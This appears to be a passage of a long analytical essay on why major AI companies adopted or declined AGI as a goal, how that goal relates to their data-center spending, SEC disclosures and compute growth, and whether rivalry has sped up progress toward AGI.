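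But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The scaling paper and GPT-3 both came out in 2020, and none of the largest technology companies adopted AGI as a company-wide goal in the next two years. Anthropic's founders did act on the evidence in that period, and High-Flyer may have done so when it bought its chips. Executives elsewhere may have needed more time, or a demonstration they could try themselves.

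Some of the people who knew the evidence best started AI companies without making AGI the goal. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded Cohere in Toronto, helped write the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded Mistral in Paris, helped write DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Both companies train general-purpose language models. A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess words, so someone can accept it and still doubt that it leads to AGI. The technology made AGI a more plausible goal but did not force anyone to adopt it.

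### The case for ChatGPT

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba did not follow for more than four and a half years. Within 14 months of ChatGPT's release, Google, Amazon and Meta had all taken up AGI in some form, though Amazon did little more than name a team after it. If the charter had been enough to move them, they should have moved sooner. Even Microsoft, which knew OpenAI's ambitions well, invested in OpenAI in 2019 largely because its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was worried about Google's products.

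ChatGPT was also a big enough shock to explain a change of strategy. *AI Generated Business*, journalist Brian Merchant's 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes Google and Facebook hastily starting new product work in response. UBS analysts said they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster.

However, a declaration that rivals ignored in 2018 might have influenced them in 2023. Google had little reason to worry when a small nonprofit said it would build AGI. Once the same organisation had one of the fastest-growing apps in history, its ambitions were easier to believe. ChatGPT might then have prompted rivals to react, while the charter might have helped determine how they reacted. The dates cannot rule this out, because rivals had seen both the charter and ChatGPT by the end of 2022.

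ChatGPT also explains the timing of companies' reactions better than their choice of AGI. Microsoft sold assistants built on OpenAI's models for more than two years while its contract barred it from pursuing AGI. Mistral's founders saw the same opportunity as the large companies. Mensch was at DeepMind and his co-founders were at Meta when "the hour came with GPT", as he told Gil in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*. They started a company to compete in language models but did not say they were building AGI.

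### The companies that declined

Mensch criticised the goal in 2024, telling The New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI (Fortune, 2024). He has also called American executives' warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* (2026).

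Mistral instead sells "sovereign" AI, which lets customers keep control of their data, models and computers. It publishes open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves, and says it supports more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC. Mistral rejected AGI, but it still competes to build more capable models. When it raised €3 billion in September 2026, it said the money would significantly expand its frontier research (Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*).

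Cohere's objection to pursuing AGI is partly scientific. Its co-founder Nick Frosst said of reaching AGI by spending more on the technology, "As a scientist, I really don't think that's ever going to happen" (Balakrishnan, 2024, *Cohere’s Nick Frosst says it’s time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence*). He thought companies would build more sustainable businesses by being clear about what AI can do, such as summarising doctors' notes. In 2025 he called Altman's claims about the technology's power and dangers "academically disingenuous" and cited GPT-5 as evidence that more computing power might not make a better product (BetaKit, *Academically disingenuous*). That example is weaker now, because GPT-6 Astra came out of a much larger training run a year later and was far more capable.

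Cohere makes smaller models for businesses and governments, including two that fit on a pair of GPUs. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined company would have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and would sell sovereign AI, as Mistral does.

Apple is the largest company that never publicly adopted the goal of building AGI. It added AI features to its phones and computers in 2024, with ChatGPT as an optional helper for Siri. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple could decline the goal because it sells devices and can license AI from companies that are pursuing AGI, an option it would lose if they all gave up.

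Yann LeCun's position was different, because he worked for Meta, which did adopt the goal. He thinks that text prediction will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that machines need to learn how the physical world works. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue this approach at his own startup, AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He objects to the word AGI and to the industry's main method more than to the goal of building machines as intelligent as people.

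Satya Nadella and Dario Amodei have also criticised AGI, but their companies are not good examples of firms choosing not to pursue it. Nadella called claims to have reached an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking", but Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI gave him a financial reason to set a high standard for what counts as AGI. In November 2025, Microsoft started a team to build superintelligence.

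Amodei calls AGI a marketing term and prefers "powerful AI". He describes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. That would exceed most definitions of AGI, so Anthropic has rejected the word but is aiming for something at least as ambitious.

### The cost of declining

Investors have valued some startups that aim at AGI or superintelligence much more highly than Cohere or Mistral. Cohere was worth $6.8 billion in 2025, when it had raised about $1.5 billion in total, and Mistral was worth just over €21 billion in September 2026. BetaKit's *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion after its first day on the stock market that November. That is more than 40 times Mistral's valuation. The Financial Times reported in April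 2025 that Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion, although it had no product.

These comparisons involve very few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have all reached higher valuations than Mistral and Cohere, the two that declined the AGI goal. If the goal had no effect on valuations and the six were ranked at random, those two would still come last one time in 15.

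The companies also differ in too many other ways to attribute their funding differences to the AGI goal. Mistral and Cohere are based outside the United States, where startups usually have less access to venture capital, and they sell mainly to organisations rather than to hundreds of millions of consumers. Safe Superintelligence had Ilya Sutskever, one of the field's most famous researchers. The causation may also run the other way, since a company that cannot afford the largest training runs has a good reason to tell customers they don't need them. Adopting the goal does not guarantee funding either. Adept, which wanted to build "useful general intelligence", lost its founders to Amazon after two years.

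The evidence that an AGI goal attracts researchers is even thinner. Mensch told Gil that his co-founders had "a good team that we could hire from day one", so Mistral did not need the goal to get started. Apple lost Ruoming Pang, who led the team behind its main AI models, to Meta's superintelligence lab in July 2025. But Bloomberg reported that Meta had offered him a package worth more than $200 million, so his move is weak evidence that the goal attracted him. Meta lost LeCun after it reorganised around superintelligence, which suggests that the goal can put researchers off.

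Neither Mistral nor Cohere has one of the strongest models in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. But having less money and fewer chips would be enough to explain this, whatever goal they had named. Model strength may also be the wrong measure for Cohere, which deliberately makes models that are cheap to run. Apple relies on Google for its most capable models, but it might have fallen behind even if it had announced an AGI project.

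A company therefore seems able to do without the goal of AGI, at least if it has another way to attract customers. Cohere's chief executive, Gomez, seems in no hurry to list its shares, and the company made four acquisitions in Europe in 2026. Sovereign AI is partly a sales pitch too, appealing to governments and businesses that worry about depending on American companies, much as AGI appeals to investors who want a small chance of an enormous return.

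### A story that sells

If AGI is mainly a sales pitch, companies might have adopted it as a goal for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Merchant argues that OpenAI used the idea of AGI to raise money, recruit researchers and get attention long before it had a business. When asked in 2019 how the company would make money, Altman said, "The honest answer is that we have no idea." He said OpenAI had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return.

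Merchant's timeline shows that OpenAI often emphasised AGI when it needed something. It published its charter after Musk left in 2018, and the announcement of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 had AGI in the headline. In May 2024, during a run of scandals, OpenAI said its next model would move it further along the "path to AGI". The term "artificial intelligence" has a similar history. John McCarthy said he invented it because "we were trying to get money" for a summer study in 1956.

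This pattern is suggestive, but a company that is always raising money will make many of its announcements near a funding round. OpenAI also didn't mention AGI when it announced one of its biggest deals, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, though by then ChatGPT needed no promotion. Altman and Musk wrote privately about creating "the first general AI" in 2015, so they did not invent the goal for customers.

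Whether the founders believed in what they were selling matters a lot for the question of influence, though Merchant thinks it makes little difference. A rival that copied only the sales pitch should drop the goal when it stops attracting money, while one that believed in the goal should keep pursuing it under another name.

Other critics worry more about how the goal affects research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word without noticing that they want different things. Another is the "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal with too little scientific, engineering or social merit. The paper compares this to the period when industry invested heavily in expert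 systems, which followed hand-written rules, while most of the field neglected the neural networks that later proved more useful.

If the paper is right, labs could have converged on AGI without good evidence and without directly copying one another, because they all faced similar incentives. But the paper also says recent advances in language models sparked the new interest in human-level AI, which fits the common-cause explanation. Incentives could have made companies too quick to accept real evidence.

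One proposed alternative to AGI is for researchers to pursue several specific goals and let a wider range of people help choose them. *Tech giants need to stop racing to build AI gods* (Olson, 2025) suggests cutting errors in medical diagnosis by 30% or raising students' proficiency in mathematics by 15%. It would be much easier to tell whether a company had met such a goal than whether it had built AGI. But someone who thinks one general system could soon do all these things would see little reason to work on them separately. The disagreement is mostly about how likely such a system is to arrive soon.

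### Dropping the word

By the end of 2025, many executives no longer wanted to talk about AGI. Hayden Field's *It's the great AGI rebrand* (The Verge, 2025) described companies replacing the term with their own, including Meta's "personal" superintelligence, Microsoft's "humanist" superintelligence, Anthropic's "powerful AI", and Adept's "useful general intelligence", which Amazon had adopted. Jeff Dean said he tended to avoid conversations about AGI because people's definitions differed so much that the difficulty of the problem varied "by factors of a trillion".

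Field gave several reasons for the change: the term had become harder to define as AI improved, it had legal consequences in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, and it reminded the public of warnings that AI might destroy humanity. Fortune (2025) included Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, among critics who thought companies were deliberately creating confusion to avoid regulation. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, points out in *Narrative power in the AI era* that superintelligence also has an advantage for investors, because it has no endpoint and so can justify spending indefinitely.

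Field thought the new terms meant essentially the same thing as AGI. That seems right for Anthropic, and Meta's target was higher than before. Microsoft's may be a real change, because the company says it wants to solve particular problems rather than build an "unbounded" system with a high degree of autonomy. Amazon's version is so practical that it could describe almost any useful AI agent. But Amazon had mostly used its AGI team for product work, so perhaps the new label was just more accurate.

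The retreat did not last. In September 2026, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an OpenAI executive said the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of the year. The term "AGI" was also still spreading in company filings, according to the Motley Fool analysis that KIRO 7 News Seattle carried that November.

The Trump administration and Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted "superintelligence" as a friendlier name for all AI. They hoped the name would reduce public opposition to AI and data centers, according to *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026). Some AI companies planned to use the term mainly when dealing with the government. In a YouGov poll, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

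Companies evidently choose words like "AGI" with an audience in mind. But none of the leading labs stopped trying to build more general and capable systems when the term went out of fashion in 2025. This counts against the idea that the goal was only a sales pitch, though by then the labs' chatbots and coding tools were earning enough to justify much of the work.

### Who would have chosen it anyway?

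Different explanations fit different companies. The last column of this table is a judgment about what each company would probably have done if its rivals had done the same research and sold the same products but never named AGI or superintelligence as their aim.

| Company | Best explanation | Without rivals' declarations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Fear of Google and DeepMind | Might not have existed |
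| Anthropic (2021) | Technical evidence, and founders who already worked on AGI | Hard to say, since its founders came from OpenAI |
| DeepSeek (2023) | Technical evidence and curiosity | Probably the same goal |
| Google (2023) | ChatGPT for the timing; DeepMind already had the goal | The same goal and a similar merger |
| Amazon (2023) | ChatGPT | A similar team with a different name |
| xAI (2023) | Fear of other AGI developers | Probably no new company |
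| Meta (2024) | Products, and competition for researchers | Similar research, with less talk of general intelligence |
| Alibaba (2025) | Demand for computing, and perhaps DeepSeek's success | Similar spending; the goal is uncertain |
| Microsoft (2025) | Freedom from its contract, and rivals' language | A similar team, probably not named after superintelligence |

The judgments about Google and Amazon are the least likely to be wrong, since Google already owned DeepMind and Amazon mainly needed a better language model. Alibaba is the hardest to judge, because its chief executive gave commercial reasons that would apply whether or not he was also copying someone.

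A rival's goal seems to have mattered most for OpenAI and xAI, both of which Musk helped found because he did not trust the people already trying to build AGI. At the large companies, rivals' declarations affected what executives called the work and whom they could hire more than whether they did the work.

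## Did the shared goal raise investment?

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $156 billion on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips in 2022. They expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. In the years between, all four adopted AGI or superintelligence as a goal in some form. The goal may have led them to spend more, but customers also wanted more AI than the companies could supply, and that demand alone could justify a great deal of building.

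### The size of the build-out

The table shows capital expenditure, or capex, in billions of dollars. It includes equipment acquired through finance leases, which work much like loans.

| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 156 |
| 2023 | 32 | 53 | 28 | 41 | 155 |
| 2024 | 53 | 84 | 39 | 76 | 251 |
| 2025 | 91 | 135 | 72 | 118 | 416 |
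| 2026 (expected) | 195–205 | 220 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The last row shows what the companies told investors in October 2026, as compiled by the investor Charles Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Most of the earlier figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, published by Platformonomics, or are calculated from the growth rates he gives there. Alphabet's figures come from its filings, as compiled on edgar.tools. The 2022 figures for Amazon and Meta are approximate, but they are consistent with Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time*, which gives a total of $162 billion for that year, including the software company Oracle.

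The companies have so far described their 2027 spending to investors only in general terms. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending that year will probably reach $1 trillion unless the industry deliberately slows down.

Other counts differ, partly because the companies define capex differently, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives a total of only $359 billion for 2025. The companies also don't disclose exactly how much of the money goes to AI. Amazon's figure, for example, also covers warehouses, trucks and a satellite network.

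These sums are large even for the US economy, where total business investment was running at $4.3 trillion a year in early 2026, according to Axios. But companies spend most of the data center money on imports. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

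Capex did not jump when companies adopted the AGI goal. In 2023, when Google merged its AI labs and Amazon set up its AGI team, the total was $155 billion, no more than the year before, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon and Meta cut their capex that year. This is only weak evidence against either the goal or ChatGPT as a cause of the spending, because data centers take a long time to plan. Google needed more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its building noticeably.

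Meta is a better test because its announcements have exact dates. It declared general intelligence its goal in January 2024, and its capex rose 40% that year, less than Amazon's (57%), Alphabet's (63%) or Microsoft's (83%).

In 2025, when Zuckerberg raised the target to superintelligence, Meta's capex rose 84%, the largest increase of the four. But the company had planned most of that increase before he set up Superintelligence Labs in June. In January it expected to spend $60–65 billion, and it told investors that most of the year's capex would go to its core business (Meta, 2025).

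A year later, Meta (2026) gave a different explanation, saying in its 2025 results that capex would grow in 2026 to support "our Meta Superintelligence Labs efforts and core business". The goal may therefore explain part of Meta's 2026 budget, which is nearly double the previous year's. But Alphabet, which had announced no new goal, more than doubled its budget.

### Stargate, Scale AI and the price of researchers

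The goal is easier to find in OpenAI's plans. In January 2025 OpenAI and partners including SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a project to build data centers in the United States. They promised $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, according to R&D World. That averages $125 billion a year, more than Microsoft's capital spending in 2025. OpenAI later named five more US sites and described the target as 10 gigawatts.

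In its announcement, OpenAI said the partners looked forward to developing AI, and AGI in particular. It also promised American jobs and leadership in AI, which would appeal to a government whether or not AGI was near. The $500 billion was an intended investment. OpenAI could not pay anything like that from its own revenue, so the partners would have to raise the money from investors and lenders, some of whom presumably cared more about rent from data centers than about AGI.

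Meta spent heavily on people as well as buildings. It paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025. Meta reported spending $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies in 2025, up from $11 million the year before.

That summer Meta also made some researchers very large offers. Altman said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size. But The New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, double its earlier offer.

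The effect on Meta's costs was modest compared with its spending on data centers. In July Meta (2025) told investors that technical staff would be the second-largest cause of rising expenses in 2026, after infrastructure. The cost of paying employees in shares rose 22%, from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025, while the number of employees grew 6%. In dollars, capex grew almost nine times as much as this cost. The share-pay figures understate what Meta promised that summer, because companies spread the cost of share awards over several years.

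A shared goal should raise researchers' pay even if it doesn't affect data center spending, because companies with the same goal want to hire the same few people. But Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that April, so it might have tried to hire from the same labs even if it had only wanted a better assistant.

### The fear of building too little

Executives often defend the spending by comparing the risks of investing too little and too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, an analyst asked Pichai about Alphabet's AI investment. He replied that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". His answer was about infrastructure and did not mention AGI. He said that if Google built too much, it could still use the equipment elsewhere in the company, and he thought failing to stay at the front would be much worse.

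Zuckerberg made a similar comparison on a podcast in September 2025, but superintelligence was central to his argument. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built as though it would take five, the company would be poorly positioned for what he considered the most important technology in history. In October, he told analysts that Meta should build early to be ready for the most optimistic timelines. If superintelligence took longer, he said, Meta could use the extra computing power in its existing business or slow construction until it needed more capacity.

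Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made an argument similar to Pichai's in his spring 2026 letter to shareholders. He wrote that it was better to invest a little too much and catch most of the benefit than to invest too little and miss much of it. He did not mention AGI.

The argument has a standard form in economics. Suppose each unit of capacity a company lacks costs it *u* in lost business, and each unit that sits idle costs it *o*. The company should build enough capacity to meet demand with probability *u*/(*u* + *o*). If the two costs are equal, it should build for the median forecast of demand. If a shortage costs three times as much as idle capacity, the probability rises to 75%, and if nine times as much, to 90%.

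A shortage of computing power can be more expensive than a surplus even with ordinary cloud customers, because a customer who can't get enough from Amazon may move to Microsoft. A surplus also costs less if the spare machines can be reused. Pichai relied on both arguments, and neither requires a belief in AGI. Zuckerberg gave another reason to avoid a shortage, which would apply only if superintelligence came early. His remarks are therefore good evidence that the goal raised Meta's spending, while Pichai's are mainly evidence that Google feared losing its position.

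This calculation leaves out what rivals spend. Economists often use a contest model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, in which companies compete for a prize worth V and each one's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. The entry game showed when a company would join a race, and Tullock's model shows how much it would then spend. With *n* identical companies, each spends

V(*n* − 1)/*n*².

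If the prize is worth $400 billion, two companies spend $100 billion each. Four companies spend $75 billion each, so the total rises from $200 billion to $300 billion. Doubling the prize doubles the total. If executives came to believe that the first company to reach AGI would win almost everything, they would therefore spend much more, even if the chatbot market had not changed.

In this model, the companies would be better off if they all halved their budgets, since each would keep the same chance of winning. Some people at the labs see their situation this way. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a 2026 petition for a slowdown. The signers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

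But the model fits data centers only partly. In a pure contest, the losers get nothing for their spending, whereas a data center can earn rent from customers even if its owner never builds AGI. If customers want all the capacity that the four companies can supply, the companies would lose sales if they halved their budgets.

### Paying customers

Demand was strong by 2026. Jassy wrote that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it and still could not serve everyone. According to Amazon (2026), AWS grew 36.7% in the year to the second quarter, and annualized revenue from AI services passed $25 billion, up from $15 billion a quarter earlier. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that in the third quarter Google's cloud revenue more than doubled from a year before and Microsoft's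 Azure grew 48%. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer.

The labs' own sales grew even faster. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of that year. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about AI progress, but they came closer than the superforecasters or the public. Those who built for more demand than most outsiders expected have been right so far.

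Revenue explains the 2026 budgets better than the earlier ones. Jassy wrote that Amazon pays for land, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. The companies that raised their capex by 62% in 2024 were therefore counting on revenue they did not yet have. They could have done so because they expected AGI or because they expected many more people to pay for chatbots and coding tools.

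The build-out is still a large bet. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* cites a Bain & Co. estimate that it will require $2 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2030, which is 20 times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026. Other companies sell AI too, but if those two had to supply all of it, their revenue would need to double roughly once a year until the end of 2030.

Investors have started to worry about the cost. Free cash flow is the money left after a company has paid for its operations and its capex. By Fitzgerald's count, it fell 70% across the four companies in a year, to $62 billion, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's sales and earnings missed forecasts despite the growth in its cloud business, and its shares fell almost 13% the day after it reported them. Alphabet kept its spending plans despite the fall in its share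 price, and it had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

Customer demand also isn't fully separate from the AGI goal, because some of the biggest customers are AGI labs. Jassy wrote that Amazon was not investing about $200 billion "on a hunch", and his main example was a commitment by OpenAI worth more than $100 billion. Amazon (2026) reported that Anthropic was training its Claude models on a cluster of more than 500,000 of Amazon's own chips. Amazon can treat these as ordinary sales. Satya Nadella likewise described Microsoft's investments in OpenAI as commercial from the start, in testimony reported by Quartz. But OpenAI and Anthropic are buying the computing power partly to build AGI.

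The goal can therefore raise a cloud company's capital spending even if nobody at that company believes in AGI. The size of the effect depends on how the labs use the computing capacity they rent. They need some of it to serve paying users, whom they would have whatever their stated mission. They use the rest to train new models. A lab with no interest in AGI would also train new models, but it might stop at a smaller size. The labs do not publish a breakdown that would show how much of their computing use depends on the goal.

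### Amazon and Meta compared

Zuckerberg puts superintelligence at the center of Meta's plans, while Jassy justifies Amazon's budget by pointing to customers, even though Amazon had an AGI team for more than two years. If these statements determined spending, Meta should be spending more than Amazon.

Meta has spent the least of the four companies in every year since 2023. Amazon's expected capex for 2026, most of it for AWS, is more than 50% higher than Meta's. A company can spend heavily on AI without telling investors that it is building AGI.

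Meta appears to invest more than Amazon relative to its size, with capex at 36% of revenue in 2025, compared with about 19% at Amazon. However, much of Amazon's revenue comes from its shops, which need fewer computers. AWS, which says little about AGI, spent about 75% of its own revenue on capex, making it the heaviest investor relative to sales.

Meta's lack of a large cloud business is the stronger reason to think that the goal matters there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent out machines that their own researchers don't need. Platformonomics asks how Meta can earn a return on "industry-leading levels of compute", and whether better advertising is enough to justify hundreds of billions of dollars. Zuckerberg's belief in superintelligence explains this spending better than Meta's current sales do.

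Advertising still explains a good deal of Meta's capex. Meta uses AI to choose the posts and ads that people see, and its revenue grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. Its plan for making Muse, its new AI system, profitable is also fairly conventional. In October 2026 it said Muse was very costly to run but should become more than ten times as efficient within a year. Meta would probably have spent much of its capex without the superintelligence goal, but the hiring spree, the Scale AI deal and the decision to build for the earliest timelines are harder to explain without it.

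Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would probably have built most of their data centers without the shared goal, given what their customers were ordering. The goal may have influenced them more through OpenAI and Anthropic than through their own executives' announcements.

### What companies tell regulators

Public companies in the United States describe their businesses in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete disclosure can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. Misleading statements are therefore riskier in filings than in interviews or on podcasts. According to signalling theory, this usually makes filings better evidence.

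The Motley Fool found 29 companies using AGI-related language in SEC filings, according to the version of its analysis that WPXI carried in November 2026. Fourteen companies described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk. Of the 29, 21 started using such language after June 2025, the month Meta set up Superintelligence Labs. Capex was already rising well before then, so most of this language came too late to explain how the boom began.

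The language was much rarer in annual reports. Of 515 companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100, 437 cited AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used AGI-related terms. It defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence. Meta's results for 2025 also mentioned superintelligence in the first lines, while Amazon's listed dozens of achievements without mentioning AGI or superintelligence. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence from Amazon or Google with their results in October 2026, a month after the Trump administration began promoting the word as a name for all AI.

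Some filings are stronger evidence than others. The Motley Fool's count of 29 includes press releases that companies file on Form 8-K, and these can be close to advertising. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 8-K filings on AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Annual reports tend to be more sober because they must include a section on risks.

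Companies also face more legal risk for misstating facts than for overstating ambitions. US law gives them some protection for predictions if they warn that events may turn out differently, and both Meta and Amazon attach such warnings to their results. A shareholder could sue Meta for misreporting what it spent on data centers, but would have a much harder time suing because superintelligence never arrived. Meta also has a division with "superintelligence" in its name, so it could hardly describe its business without using the word.

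Although Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, it did not use the term "AGI" in its 2026 annual report, by the Motley Fool's count. The omission is hard to interpret, because Alphabet's lawyers may have seen no reason to put a term with no agreed definition into a document that shareholders can sue over.

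## Did the race bring AGI closer?

Competition can bring AGI closer by increasing funding for bigger training runs and more researchers. It can also change the dates companies announce without speeding up the work, because a lab that promises AGI in three years may find it easier to raise money than one that promises it in fifteen. Either effect would shorten forecasts, so forecasts alone can't show whether AGI is arriving sooner.

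### From spending to computing power

Money speeds up AI mainly by buying compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a lab needs a hundred times its current compute to reach some new ability. That will take 6.6 years if its compute doubles every year and 4.2 years if it triples, so the faster growth saves about 2.4 years.

Real growth has been faster than either. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November 5) by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. These two rates multiply to roughly fivefold growth, most of it from increased spending.

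Nobody knows how much rivalry added to that spending. As an illustration, if training budgets had only doubled each year without it, and chips had improved at the same rate, compute would have tripled each year. The hundredfold increase would have taken 4.2 years, so rivalry would have shortened it by about 1.3 years.

The long-run trend gives some reason to doubt that the effect was so large. Epoch AI found that training compute for AI models in general had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending, so labs were scaling up quickly long before Google, Amazon and Meta reorganised around AGI. But steady growth becomes harder to pay for. When costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a training run costs 43 times as much after three years, and a company without rivals might well have stopped scaling up sooner.

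AI chip sales jumped after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These chips also run models for paying users, so competition to sell AI products could explain the jump at least as well as a shared goal of building AGI.

Companies have yet to train anything on much of the computing capacity they have ordered since they turned to superintelligence in 2025. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice the capacity of today's largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, but not until January 2028.

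In August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, linked this spending to an ambition beyond AGI. He told a conference in Berkeley that the core investment case for the industry's capital expenditure was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, according to 鲍 in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注，核心押注"递归自我改进*. Sekhon admitted that AI revenue could not yet support the spending. Google's executives have been more cautious with investors, citing customer demand and the danger of falling behind. Sekhon's audience worked on AI, so he may have emphasised what would interest them.

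### From compute to capability

The hundredfold example assumes that ability depends on compute alone and that someone knows how much compute AGI needs, but nobody does. Compute also has diminishing returns. Under the 2020 scaling law, each further cut of about 16% in prediction error requires a model ten times larger. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has likewise risen linearly since late 2024, while compute has grown exponentially.

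Better methods can achieve the same result as more compute. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Bigger budgets alone would not explain such a large difference. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning models by about four months, so competition probably helped the method spread quickly, whether or not it helped OpenAI find it.

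Physical limits could soon make extra money less useful. Labs have increased compute partly by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic, and the longest runs should reach that length around 2027. Labs could then keep increasing compute by using more chips at once, if they can get the chips and the power.

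OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, because other companies hold much of the supply. But Epoch AI expects the top labs to take a much larger share of that total within a few years. Their growth would then depend more on how quickly the world can make chips, and a lab that outbid its rivals would mostly be moving computing power from their training runs to its own.

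### Faster releases

Google's model releases appeared to speed up in autumn 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted four models in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) dates the four Gemini 4 releases to between October 13 and November 18, just over five weeks.

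Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, said recursive self-improvement was a major reason for the faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next models, and did not claim that the process runs without people. If he is right, Google is releasing models faster partly because AI has made its researchers more productive, which could have happened without a race.

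There are less dramatic explanations too. Google's next major model was already months late in August, so some of the burst may have been a backlog. The four models also make different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can turn one advance into several products. But Google did more than that, since Artificial Analysis scored the second model, Carbon, nine points above its predecessor, Argon.

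Release dates are a poor guide to how fast the research is moving. Rivalry can lead a lab to release a model earlier without building it any sooner. In December 2025, Altman promised a new reasoning model within a week, which he could not have done unless OpenAI had already built most of it. Labs also hold back stronger models. Five days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Curi and colleagues reported.

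### Where rivalry slows research

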